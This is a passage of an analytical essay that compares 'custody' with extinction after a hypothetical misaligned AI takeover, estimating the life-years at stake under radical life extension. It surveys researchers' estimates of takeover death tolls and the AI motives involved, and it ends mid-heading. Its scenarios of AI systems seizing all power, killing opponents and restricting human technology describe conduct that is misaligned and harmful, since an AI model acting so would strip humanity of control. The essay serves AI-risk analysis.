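# Radical life extension under AI custody and what existing people would gain by surviving

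## Custody, extinction and the people who count

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, whose goals go against what their developers intended, seize effectively all power from humans. Takeover is different from human extinction, since killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive is only one thing an AI might do after seizing power. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a speculative essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that literal extinction is unlikely, even though large fractions of humanity would die.

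*Extinction* here means that everyone alive at the time of an AI takeover dies because of it. *Custody* means that an AI holds all power after a takeover and existing people stay alive under its control. People in custody might live well or miserably, and either way they could do little about it. If a takeover kills some people and spares others, we can count each survivor as in custody and each death as we would count a death in extinction.

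Custody and extinction both follow a loss of human control, so the comparison is between two bad outcomes. Even a large difference between them is not a reason to let a takeover happen. The comparison also doesn't show how custody compares with a future in which people keep control and cure ageing themselves.

Someone who cares about people alive today would ordinarily put the gain from custody over extinction at a few decades of life per person, but it could be much larger, because an AI able to take over the world might also be able to cure ageing. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. In his model, a launch either goes well or kills everyone immediately. He doesn't model a launch that goes badly but leaves people living under the AI, so the paper doesn't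 show whether they would get any of those extra centuries.

### Whose lives go into the sum

How much better custody is than extinction depends heavily on who counts. Philosophers study the general problem as population axiology, which Hilary Greaves's *Population axiology* describes as an ordering of states of affairs from worse to better, where the number of people who ever live may differ between them. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice counts too. Under totalism, the simplest such view, the value of an outcome is the number of people who ever live in it multiplied by their average lifetime well-being, so an extra happy person makes the outcome better.

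Person-affecting views start from the thought that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one individual, a condition stated in Gustaf Arrhenius's *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009). Many defenders add that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. Together, these claims imply that creating a happy person who affects nobody else cannot improve the world. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this attitude in a slogan that Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

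*Presentism* is the view that we should rank outcomes only by the interests of people who exist now. *Necessitarianism* is the view that we should rank them only by the interests of people who exist whichever outcome comes about. Arrhenius points out that every present person is also a necessary person. The reverse is not true, since some people who do not exist yet will exist whatever anyone chooses.

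Suppose, for example, that a takeover happens ten years from today. Ana is 30 now. Ben will be born in five years, so he will exist whether the takeover ends in custody or extinction. Cleo will be born ten years after the takeover, but only if it ends in custody. The example leaves out life extension for now and assumes that everyone under custody lives to 80 and that all years are equally good. The table shows how many life-years each of them lives after the takeover (one life-year is one year lived by one person).

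| | Extinction | Custody | Presentism | Necessitarianism | Totalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, alive today | 0 | 40 | counts | counts | counts |
| Ben, conceived before the takeover | 0 | 75 | ignored | counts | counts |
| Cleo, born under custody | never exists | 80 | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Gain from custody | | | 40 | 115 | 195 |

Elliott Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* calls people "extra" if their welfare does not matter in the usual way on a given view. Presentists count both Ben and Cleo as extra, while necessitarians count only Cleo.

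### Births before and after the takeover

For a presentist, custody is worth 40 life-years when judged today and 115 when judged on the day before the takeover, only because Ben has come into existence by then. Deaths matter as well as births. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A person alive today who dies before the takeover counts for a presentist now, but the takeover's outcome doesn't affect how long that person lives.

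The table counts Ben as a necessary person, but that status depends on which options are available. Suppose people today could also choose a policy that delays advanced AI by a decade. The policy would alter the details of a great many lives, and Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, observes that most people would never have existed if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before conception. Under the delay policy, then, Ben's parents very probably have a different child. Because Ben would no longer exist under all the options, a necessitarian has to stop counting him, even when comparing custody with extinction, where he exists in both outcomes. Greaves uses a case with this structure to object that necessitarianism makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on what other options are available.

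So for a choice that people make today, with effects that spread widely, necessitarianism counts mostly the same people as presentism. For the bare comparison, where the two histories are identical up to the takeover, it counts everyone alive on the day of the takeover. The definition of extinction uses the same group, which is also the natural one to use when asking what survivors would gain.

Cleo has no weight on either view. Whether the AI lets people in custody have children, and how those children fare, affects the gain only through its effect on people who already count. Parfit imagined a case very close to custody with long lives and no births, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, nothing has gone wrong in this case.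 Parfit thought that conclusion deeply mistaken, given what later generations could achieve over the next million or billion years.

Presentism and necessitarianism, in the plain forms above, also disregard the misery of people who would not otherwise exist, which is harder to accept. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) describes a country that adopts an energy policy that slightly benefits present people, but whose waste ruins the lives of future people who would not have existed without the policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy is an improvement. By the same reasoning, an AI could treat existing people well and breed new people who live in misery, and the result would still count as an improvement. As Thornley notes, many philosophers therefore find it implausible to ignore bad extra lives. Some adopt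 an asymmetric view, on which bad extra lives count but good ones do not. The plain forms of presentism and necessitarianism lack this asymmetry, so adopting it would mean subtracting the suffering of people born under custody from whatever gain those forms yield.

### What extinction costs

John Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, separates killing a person from "subtracting" one, which means not bringing into existence someone who would otherwise have existed. A takeover that ends in extinction kills everyone alive and subtracts everyone who would have come after them. Under presentism and necessitarianism, the subtraction is no loss, because it deprives nobody who counts of a life. The only loss is then from the killings, each of which deprives a person of the life they would otherwise have had.

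If N people count and would live an average of L more years under custody, the loss from extinction is N × L life-years. Once N is fixed, the loss depends only on L, so if every year counts the same and people under custody would live twenty times as long, extinction is twenty times as bad for them. The sum includes nothing further for the end of the species or for the civilisation that never happens. People may care about what follows their deaths, but a count of life-years misses any part of their welfare that has no date. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) mentions posthumous fame as a possible example.

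On an impersonal view, by contrast, the length of existing people's lives can make almost no difference to the total. Thornley supposes, for illustration, that a good future on Earth contains a hundred quadrillion lives (10<sup>17</sup>). The roughly eight billion people alive now are less than a ten-millionth of that number. If they lived twenty times as long, and each counted as twenty lives, their share would still be less than two millionths. These figures don't settle whether custody would include any such future, or whether the AIs themselves have welfare that an impersonal view should count in both outcomes.

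Life extension can add no value on an impersonal view. Arrhenius compares two populations with the same welfare per year. In one, five billion people live for 100 years and then another five billion do the same. In the other, five billion people live for 200 years. The totals are equal, so a totalist is indifferent. A necessitarian prefers the longer lives, because the original five billion each gain a century and their replacements don't count. Critical-level utilitarianism, an impersonal view that subtracts a fixed amount k from the value of each life, also favours the 200-year lives. That population has five billion fewer lives, so its value is higher by five billion times k. Arrhenius still rejects this view, because it can rank adding people who suffer above adding a larger number of people whose lives are worth living. Many people prefer extension to replacement, but Masny (2025), in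 *Extension and replacement*, says that a fully compelling justification is hard to find in the literature, and offers a new one.

Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism as a complete theory, and illustrates why with two futures that differ only in whether everyone born later lives in bliss or in hell. A presentist has to call them equally good. Necessitarianism has had at least one explicit advocate, David Heyd. Broome finds neutrality about new people very attractive but rejects it. He imagines adding a woman to a population. Her life falls in the range where additions are neutral, so the world is no worse. He then shortens a man's life from eighty years to sixty and raises the woman's well-being by more than enough to make up for it, so the world improves. The final world therefore cannot be worse than the original, even though the only differences are one harm and one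 supposedly neutral addition.

These objections weaken the theories more than the arithmetic. Almost any plausible view gives existing people's interests some weight, and anyone who holds such a view needs to know how large those interests are. Presentism and necessitarianism help isolate that quantity, even for someone who rejects both as complete accounts of what matters.

### The argument in steps

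The case for a very large gain from custody runs as follows.

1. After a takeover, custody spares people whom extinction would kill, and each of them keeps whatever life remains. For the size of that gain, see *How many years of life are at stake*.
2. The AI could give the people it spares *radical life extension*, an increase in healthy lifespan to centuries or more. It would need a reason to bother, for which see *Whether an AI in control would extend the lives of people it spares*. It would also need a method. The biological route comes under *Whether ageing can be cured*. *Preserving brains and running them as software* covers brain preservation, which means fixing or cooling a brain so that its structure lasts until someone can repair or read it, and uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer.
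3. The extended lives count for the people who have them. This fails if the person who wakes up is somebody else (*Whether a revived or uploaded person is the same person*), and it weakens if later centuries matter less than earlier decades (*How much a very long life is worth to the person living it*).
4. So life extension multiplies the gain from custody over extinction. For the size of the result once each earlier step has a probability attached, see *The expected gain and the ranking of custody and extinction*.

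The *multiplier* is the gain with life extension divided by the gain without it. Bostrom's two life expectancies would make it 35 if the AI were certain to extend everyone's life and each year counted the same. The multiplier changes how much Ana gains or loses in custody, but not whether she gains or loses. Custody is better than extinction for her only if her life there is worth living. If that life is worse than death, and equally bad every year, an AI that keeps her alive for 1,400 years instead of 40 does her 35 times as much harm.

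## How many years of life are at stake

Bostrom's baseline of 40 remaining years per person is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and the median age of people alive today, a little over 30. If medicine never improves, the eight billion people now alive would therefore lose 320 billion life-years to extinction. Every year counts equally in this total and in those below.

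An earlier estimate, in Lewis (2018), *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, was lower. Lewis took 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years each and 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis called this a very naive calculation. It underestimates the years remaining because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, and anyone who is already 38 has lived past those ages.

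A life table avoids the error because it gives the years remaining at each age. In the UN's table for 2026, reproduced by the statistics site GeoRank, a 38-year-old has 40.7 years left on average and a 31-year-old has 47.1. Remaining years fall almost in a straight line with age, so the figure for a person of average age should be close to the average over everyone. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives a 2026 world population of 8.30 billion. The total is then about 340 billion life-years if the average age is 38, and about 390 billion if it is 31.

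Even these totals may be slightly low, since a life table holds death rates fixed. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. So 40 years is a reasonable round number, though probably a few years too low. A higher baseline makes extinction worse but the multiplier smaller. With a baseline of 47 years, a lifespan of 1,400 years is 30 times as long, rather than 35.

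### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

The figure of 1,400 years comes from the mortality hazard, the chance per year that a living person dies. If the hazard stays constant at m, the chance of still being alive after t years is e<sup>−mt</sup>. Life expectancy is the sum of these chances over all future time, because a year that someone has a 60% chance of living through adds 0.6 of a year to their average. This sum equals 1/m. If one person in fifty dies each year, for example, people live another fifty years on average.

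A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of death of 1/40, or 2.5%. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation could lower everyone's risk to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. He uses 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

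Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, so the figure depends on safety as well as biology. Worldwide, the annual risk of death at age 20 is 0.13%, which would give a life expectancy of only about 770 years. Reaching 1,400 would take both a cure for ageing and the safety of a rich country.

At a constant annual risk of death of 1 in 1,400, people would live 1,400 more years on average, but half would die within 970 years and one in ten within 150, while another one in ten would live for more than 3,200.

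The table gives the lifespans for several levels of hazard, assuming that everyone benefits from the day of the takeover.

| Under custody | Hazard per year | Years per person | Life-years for eight billion people | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates double | 5% | 20 | 160 billion | 0.5 |
| No new medicine | 2.5% | 40 | 320 billion | 1 |
| Modest medical gains | 1.7% | 60 | 480 billion | 1.5 |
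| Cure for ageing | 0.07% | 1,400 | 11 trillion | 35 |
| Cure for ageing, and all other causes of death cut tenfold | 0.007% | 14,000 | 112 trillion | 350 |
| Backup copies of people | the rate at which every copy is lost | no fixed figure | no fixed figure | no fixed figure |

The first row is a reminder that custody could be more dangerous than life today. An AI that spared people but let hospitals and farms decay would leave them with fewer than their 40 remaining years. The 60-year row is Bostrom's own case for a future in which the underlying processes of ageing somehow remain untreated. Those 20 extra years add up to 160 billion life-years across the population, but they don't change the scale of the comparison.

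Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also reduce infections, accidents and suicides. Reaching 14,000 years would require every remaining cause of death to become ten times rarer. If accidents make up four fifths of the remaining risk of death and only they become ten times rarer, the risk falls to 28% of what it was and life expectancy rises to 5,000 years. Most deaths would then come from the other causes.

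If someone could restore a person from backup copies, a fatal accident would end that person's life only if the copies failed too. Bostrom mentions uploading with periodic backups as a route to vastly longer lifespans but doesn't estimate how long they would be.

The table counts years without adjusting for their quality. To adjust for it, Bostrom gives each year a weight q, so that a life is worth q/m instead of 1/m. If custody made every year half as good as one today, the gain over extinction would halve both with and without a cure, so the multiplier would still be 35. The multiplier changes only if the cure itself makes years better or worse. It would probably make them better, since people who reach 60 now can expect about 22 more years, of which only 14 are healthy.

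### If the cure comes late

An AI might spare people at once but take years to develop a cure, or to get round to it. Some of the people it spared would die in the meantime. Bostrom has a formula for a wait of this kind, which he uses to decide when to launch superintelligence. Without its term for a launch that kills everyone, the formula describes people who are already in custody and waiting. If m<sub>0</sub> is the hazard before the cure, m<sub>1</sub> the hazard after it, and T the number of years until it arrives, then

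expected years = (1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>T</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>T</sup>/m<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the average number of years people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the life expectancy of those who do.

If the cure is ten years away and the hazard is 2.5% a year, the chance of surviving until then is e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 78%. People live 8.8 years on average before the cure. The expected years after it are 78% of 1,400, or 1,090, so the total is about 1,100 years and the multiplier falls from 35 to 27. If the cure is 40 years away, only 37% survive until then. The expected years before and after the cure are 25 and 515, which gives a total of 540 years and a multiplier of 13.5.

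In this model, the first year of delay reduces the average person's expected life by about 34 years, because so much future life depends on surviving that year. Across eight billion people, the loss is roughly 270 billion life-years, nearly as many as they would lose to extinction if there were no cure.

### Real death rates

The model gets the average length of life about right but overstates early deaths about threefold. Its constant hazard of 2.5% implies 200 million deaths in the first year. According to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), 63 million people died in 2025, or 0.8% of about 8.2 billion. INED lists almost the same rate for 2026, at 7.7 deaths per thousand people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, close to the 170,463 in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), also implies about the same rate.

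The discrepancy arises because the world's population is fairly young and the hazard rises steeply with age, from 0.16% a year at 30 to 1.03% at 60 and 5.86% at 80. A constant hazard spreads the same deaths evenly over the years, so too many people die young and some live impossibly long. A 30-year-old in the model has a 22% chance of dying within ten years and a 5% chance of reaching 150. In GeoRank's life table, 1.9% of 30-year-olds die within ten years and only 1.5% reach 100.

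With real death rates, a delay takes far fewer expected years from people who are young now than it does in the model. A 30-year-old has a 98% chance of surviving a ten-year wait for a cure and a 76% chance of surviving a 40-year one. That gives about 1,380 expected years with the shorter wait and 1,100 with the longer one, compared with 1,100 and 540 in the model.

The loss from the first year of delay also falls. If 63 million people die who would otherwise have lived 1,400 years each, about 88 billion life-years are lost. That is a third of what the model implies, but still more than a quarter of the 320 billion at stake without any cure.

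For very long waits, the model instead overstates survival. It predicts that 22% of today's 30-year-olds will be alive in sixty years, compared with 19.5% in the life table. In seventy years, the figures are 17% and 1.5%. As today's population ages, a larger share of it will die each year, so a cure that arrives a century after the takeover would reach almost nobody who was an adult at the time of the takeover.

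### How the gain varies with age

Without a cure for aging, the young gain the most years from being spared. A 20-year-old has 57 years left on average and an 80-year-old has 8.5, so the 20-year-old gains nearly seven times as many years from custody rather than extinction. The effect of a cure on this difference depends on the kind of cure and when it arrives.

Bostrom's figure assumes rejuvenation, which would lower an 80-year-old's annual risk of death to that of a healthy person in their early twenties. A weaker treatment might stop ageing without reversing it. People's annual risk of death, m, would then stay at the level for their present age, and they would live another 1/m years on average. The table uses worldwide death rates for the years before a cure and for the weaker treatment, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years for anyone rejuvenated.

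| Age at takeover | Years left, no cure | Ageing stops but does not reverse | Rejuvenation at once | Rejuvenation after 10 years | Rejuvenation after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 770 | 1,400 | 1,390 | 1,260 |
| 30 | 48 | 630 | 1,400 | 1,380 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 30 | 210 | 1,400 | 1,320 | 320 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 17 | 1,400 | 530 | 8.5 |

If rejuvenation is immediate, everyone can expect the same number of further years, so the improvement over having no cure is greatest for the old. Rejuvenation multiplies remaining life expectancy by about 24 for the 20-year-old and 165 for the 80-year-old. Bostrom similarly concludes that, other things equal, people who are old or ill should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and healthy.

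A treatment that only stops ageing gives the old very little. An 80-year-old gets 17 more years instead of 8.5, while a 20-year-old gets 770. Delaying the treatment has a similar effect. After ten years, most of the people who were 80 at the start are dead, and after 40 years all of them are, along with about four fifths of those who were 50. These differences are lost in an average over the whole population. A multiplier of 13.5 could mean that everyone gets a moderately long life, or that some people get 1,400 years and the others die before the treatment arrives.

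Remaining life expectancy also depends on where people live. Across the 197 countries that GeoRank lists, the average age at which today's 30-year-olds will die ranges from 65 to 87, which leaves them 35 to 57 years. Poorer countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average years remaining but, as Bostrom notes, doesn't close it. If a cure reached everyone, this difference would be small compared with the length of the new lives. If the AI extended lives in some places and not in others, the gap would grow from about twenty years to more than a thousand.

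### Why a very long life still ends

Someone cured of ageing does not have to die at any particular age, but their life expectancy is still finite as long as some risk of death remains every year. If that risk stays at one in a million per year, people live a million years on average, and almost none reach ten million.

People in custody also share the risk that the AI fails, loses a conflict or stops caring about them. Hazards add together, so if each person's own hazard is m and the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone is c, life expectancy is 1/(m + c). The table shows life expectancy for two illustrative values of c. The last row assumes that backups rescue people from 99% of the deaths that would otherwise occur at the 1,400-year hazard, but don't help when the AI fails or turns against people.

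| | No shared risk | Shared risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Shared risk of 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for ageing | 1,400 years | 1,380 | 580 |
| Other causes of death also cut tenfold | 14,000 | 12,300 | 930 |
| Cure for ageing, with backups | 140,000 | 58,000 | 990 |

A shared risk of death of one in a thousand per year limits life expectancy to a thousand years, so better medicine and even backups make little difference. The reliability of the AI then matters more than anything it does for people's bodies. The same risk would be hard to notice over a normal lifetime, because it leaves a 96% chance of surviving 40 years.

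The size of the shared risk is very uncertain. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about futures in which AIs leave humanity a small share of resources, gives a reason to think it could be tiny. If AIs care about people even slightly, and are competent enough to stop their own values from drifting, that minimal care could last indefinitely. One commenter calls this a very fragile equilibrium, in which valuing humans slightly less leads to fast or slow extinction. The essay's argument holds only if the AIs control drift in all their descendants, however distant. That is a strong assumption when the calculations depend on risks of one in a thousand a year.

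The shared risk could fall over time, though. Suppose it starts at one in a thousand a year and halves every century as the AI becomes more secure. The risks for all future years then add up to about 0.14, which leaves an 87% chance (e<sup>−0.14</sup>) that the disaster never happens. If each person's own hazard shrank in the same way, some people would never die of anything on this list, and the average lifespan would be infinite.

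Uncertainty about the hazard pulls average life expectancy towards the longest lifespans. If life expectancies of 1,400 and 14,000 years are equally likely, the average is 7,700 years, whereas averaging the two hazards gives a life expectancy of only about 2,500 years. Any chance that the hazard is zero, however small, makes the average infinite. Bostrom avoids this problem by restricting his paper to ordinary facts and considerations. He notes that outside them, expected remaining lifespan might be infinite with or without superintelligence.

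Physics probably rules out living forever. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, and the accelerating expansion of the universe prevents travel to the rest. Long after the last stars have burned out, black holes will evaporate too, and protons might decay. A person needs some energy for every year of life, whether as a body or as software, so a finite supply supports only a finite number of years.

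None of this would prevent a life of 1,400 or 14,000 years, but it does limit how far the table could extend. People in custody would also have only the share of resources the AI allowed them. If that share could support R life-years at a given rate of energy use, eight billion people could live an average of at most R/8 billion years each, and less if each person used more energy. Children born under custody would draw on the same supply, leaving fewer years for people already alive.

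## Whether an AI in control would extend the lives of people it spares

An AI could spare everyone and still let them all die of old age. To give people 1,400 more years instead of 40, it would have to treat their aging, or at least let them develop a treatment themselves. Several researchers have estimated how many people would survive a takeover, but none of the estimates below includes how many survivors would get treatment. That number depends largely on why the AI kept them alive.

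### Estimates of who would survive

In an essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaged over the ways it could go. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He considers industrial growth the largest danger, because an AI that built up industry as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. He gives such growth a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone.

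Seizing power could be deadly too, since a weak AI may find it easier to win by killing its opponents. In cases where industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The possibility that the AI wants people dead adds a 4% chance of extinction. Including industrial growth, the total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another quarter of the population to the average death toll.

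In a later comment under the essay, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, to perhaps 35%. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%, which is up from 15% if it covers industrial growth alone but unchanged if it covers every cause.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, estimated in a comment on Nate Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. This is the probability of a huge death toll, whereas Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people killed, so the two agree less closely than they seem to. A comment on another Soares post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), appears to be Greenblatt's. It originally gave a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people, but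 was later edited to give a 20% chance of that and a 40% chance that it kills more than half.

For life extension, the definitions of killing and extinction matter more than the numbers. Under the definition in the comment with the edited figures, an AI that lets everyone live a normal human lifespan but doesn't grant immortality hasn't killed them. Someone could therefore accept those figures and still expect no survivor to reach 130. Greenblatt's essay counts an outcome as extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. By that definition, an AI that spared everyone but extended no one's life and prevented all births would cause extinction, even though a 30-year-old would still live the 48 more years they can expect today.

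The closest thing to a probability that AIs would treat ageing in the people they spare is Greenblatt's estimate of how much AIs would want to keep humans alive. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small motivation to do so, whether from their own preferences or because someone else rewards them for it. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. An AI that wanted to keep each person alive would want to cure ageing, because ageing would otherwise kill most of them. But "keep humans alive" could also mean keeping humanity going, which implies nothing about how long anyone lives.

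### What it would cost

Greenblatt thinks that if an AI held back its industry enough for people to survive, it would probably lose less than a month, and very likely less than a year. During that delay, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use.

Of the options Christiano considers, preserving the Earth would take the largest share of an AI's resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on all sorts of odd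 goals.

The reachable universe contains four billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars in each, so a trillionth of it is 400 million stars and a billionth is four galaxies.

An AI that spares people has already accepted the loss from doing so. To extend their lives, it must also find a cure, deliver it and support people for longer. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use roughly two quadrillionths (2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>) of the Sun's output. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even several superintelligent AI police officers per human would use little energy compared with the humans' own metabolism. If that is right, the same should be true of a superintelligent doctor for each person.

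The effect of longer lives on the resources needed to support people depends on births. If the AI keeps the population constant, it supports the same number of people each year whether they are the original eight billion or their descendants. If it allows no births and doesn't extend lives, everyone will have died in about a century and it will have no one left to support. An AI that was merely unwilling to kill anyone would then save some resources by letting people age. The saving is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy, but it might matter to an AI that wanted the Earth in particular. Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning the planet into a giant data centre. Such an AI might be willing to wait a century for the site, but not a millennium.

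In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that an AI that gives humanity any resources at all has no reason to use those resources badly. A superintelligence would already know how to do things well, and its only lasting constraints would be matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful out of them. A technologically mature AI would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to harm them in this way. Humanity would stay small and powerless, but Nesov thinks it would otherwise live as well as its share of matter allowed.

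On this argument, it would be strange for an AI to give people resources but leave ageing uncured. But Nesov's claim is about "the future of humanity", which he defines as everything that develops out of present civilisation, including minds that were never human. He accepts that a very stingy AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. His argument is therefore a reason to expect good conditions for whoever receives the resources, but it leaves open whether the people alive at the takeover would be among them.

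One commenter doubts that an AI would provide for people just because doing so would take few of its resources. Leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might be to an AI what a couple of dollars is to a billionaire, yet billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who could use it. Nesov replies that billionaires can't afford to solve every such problem, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous thing that an AI could preserve with modest resources. The commenter also notes that recipients of philanthropy don't choose what they receive. An AI might therefore provide a museum or a store of brain scans instead of medical treatment.

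### Slight caring and fixed shares

The resource argument assumes that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay calls this a fallacy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that cared a little about the Earth might always prefer an extra galaxy to the Earth.

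Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning that a billionth would buy a great deal. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. His critic thinks that willingness to give up a fixed share describes humans well but describes agents trained by reinforcement learning poorly, because that training rewards a system for achieving its goals. Another critic argues that ignoring scale in this way would cripple a superintelligence's other abilities.

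Nobody can settle this question by observing a superintelligence. But the objection that an AI would rather keep the resources is a stronger reason to doubt that it would spare people than to doubt that it would treat the people it spared. An AI that always chose more resources would kill everyone, leaving no survivors to treat. An AI that spared people would already have given up far more resources than a cure would take.

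Another commenter supposes that each person needs 100 times their body weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. If a kilogram can perform 10<sup>35</sup> operations a second, the matter needed to keep one 80-kilogram person alive could instead perform about 10<sup>39</sup> operations a second. The commenter concludes that no biological humans would remain after a takeover. But the matter for all eight billion people would be about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, so the conclusion again depends on whether the AI cares about the absolute amount of matter it gives up or the share.

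An AI's slight concern for people could fail to get them treated for some of the same reasons it could fail to keep them alive. Greenblatt worries that the AI might be impatient, or that rival AIs might be unable to agree to stop racing one another. Both problems are worst in the first months, when holding back industry would be a large sacrifice. They could delay a cure without preventing it, although a long delay would be fatal for the old. He also considers an AI that has a tiny wish to help but never acts on it, just as human organisations usually neglect their very small priorities. He thinks this is unlikely to stop an AI from sparing people. It seems likelier to stop the AI from treating them, because it can spare people largely by avoiding certain actions, while curing them requires it to start a project.

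One critic argues that a slight preference is unlikely to carry an AI through a plan with many steps, because the AI can change its mind at each one. If it had a 99% chance of continuing at every step, it would complete a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Supporting people for 1,400 years involves many such decisions, and each chance that the AI switches to something it prefers adds to the risk of death that all of them share.

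If several AIs share power, people survive only if all of them hold back, because any AI that wrecks the Earth can kill everyone. Life-extension treatment is easier in one respect, since it needs only one AI willing to commit the resources, provided the others don't stop it.

### How the motive affects lifespan

Cost is probably not the main obstacle, so lifespan depends mostly on exactly what the AI wants. The table gives the most natural consequence of each motive for people alive at the takeover. It assumes a cure is possible and takes the figures of 40 and 1,400 years from the earlier calculations.

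| Why the AI keeps people | What would satisfy it | Further years for existing people |
|---|---|---|
| It wants them to get what they want | Treatment for anyone who asks | About 1,400 or more |
| It wants to leave them alone | Not interfering | About 40, or more if they find a cure themselves |
| It values humans as a kind | A breeding population | About 40 for those it keeps, and none for the rest |
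| Others will pay it to preserve humans | Whatever the buyer wants, perhaps stored copies | Possibly none until someone runs the copies |
| Training partly succeeded in making it helpful | Some version of helping people | Probably long, but perhaps in altered form |
| It respects human property | Selling medicine at a price | Long for those who can pay |

An AI could have several of these motives at once, and a stronger motive could override a kinder one.

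### Respect for what people want

Christiano bases his case for survival on the observation that humans care a little about the preferences of agents too weak to threaten them. With cows, for example, he means caring whether the actual animals get what they want, as distinct from liking cows in general, which someone could satisfy better by designing improved cow-shaped objects. This attitude towards people would lead most directly from AI custody to very long lives, because an AI that held it would give life-extending treatment to those who wanted it and leave out those who didn't.

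A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* describes a more limited form of respect, in which an AI avoids trampling on creatures that already exist. It wouldn't create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone, perhaps with only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe. Such an AI would have no particular reason to cure anyone. People would have to develop the cure themselves, and how long that took would depend on the tools the AI allowed them.

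An AI in control might not allow much life extension. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which gives the first a reason to stop them from trying. It could do so by keeping them at a low level of technology, and a ban broad enough to prevent new AIs could easily prevent advanced medicine too. Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system and stuck forever with simple technology. The commenter who suggested AI police replies that survivors would more probably get a small share of resources, and that the AI could avoid both restrictions using few of its own. With enough supervision, people could have modern laboratories without being able to build a rival AI, and an AI able to supervise every laboratory could also give them the medicine directly.

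Soares has a more basic doubt about respect. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might similarly want to improve people before giving them what they wanted. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion, expects an AI with some concern for humans to direct that concern towards an idealised human. He suspects that, after enough reflection, he himself wouldn't favour minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over others that might have existed. If an AI reasoned this way, existing people could die and be replaced by something more appealing.

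Christiano finds this a strange account of helping. He argues that if a group of creatures hates the help someone proposes, the person would normally try something else, and that most people would notice that the creatures didn't want to be murdered. Another participant adds that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it could predict would lead to horrifying results. Habryka answers that the AI's reflection need not seem horrifying to the AI, because it starts from different assumptions and preferences.

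Ageing is a relatively easy case for Christiano's side. An AI can learn that a patient with heart failure would like to recover without having to work out what people would want after a thousand years of reflection, which it could get badly wrong. But Habryka's objection still stands if the AI never cared about the patient.

### Humans as a kind

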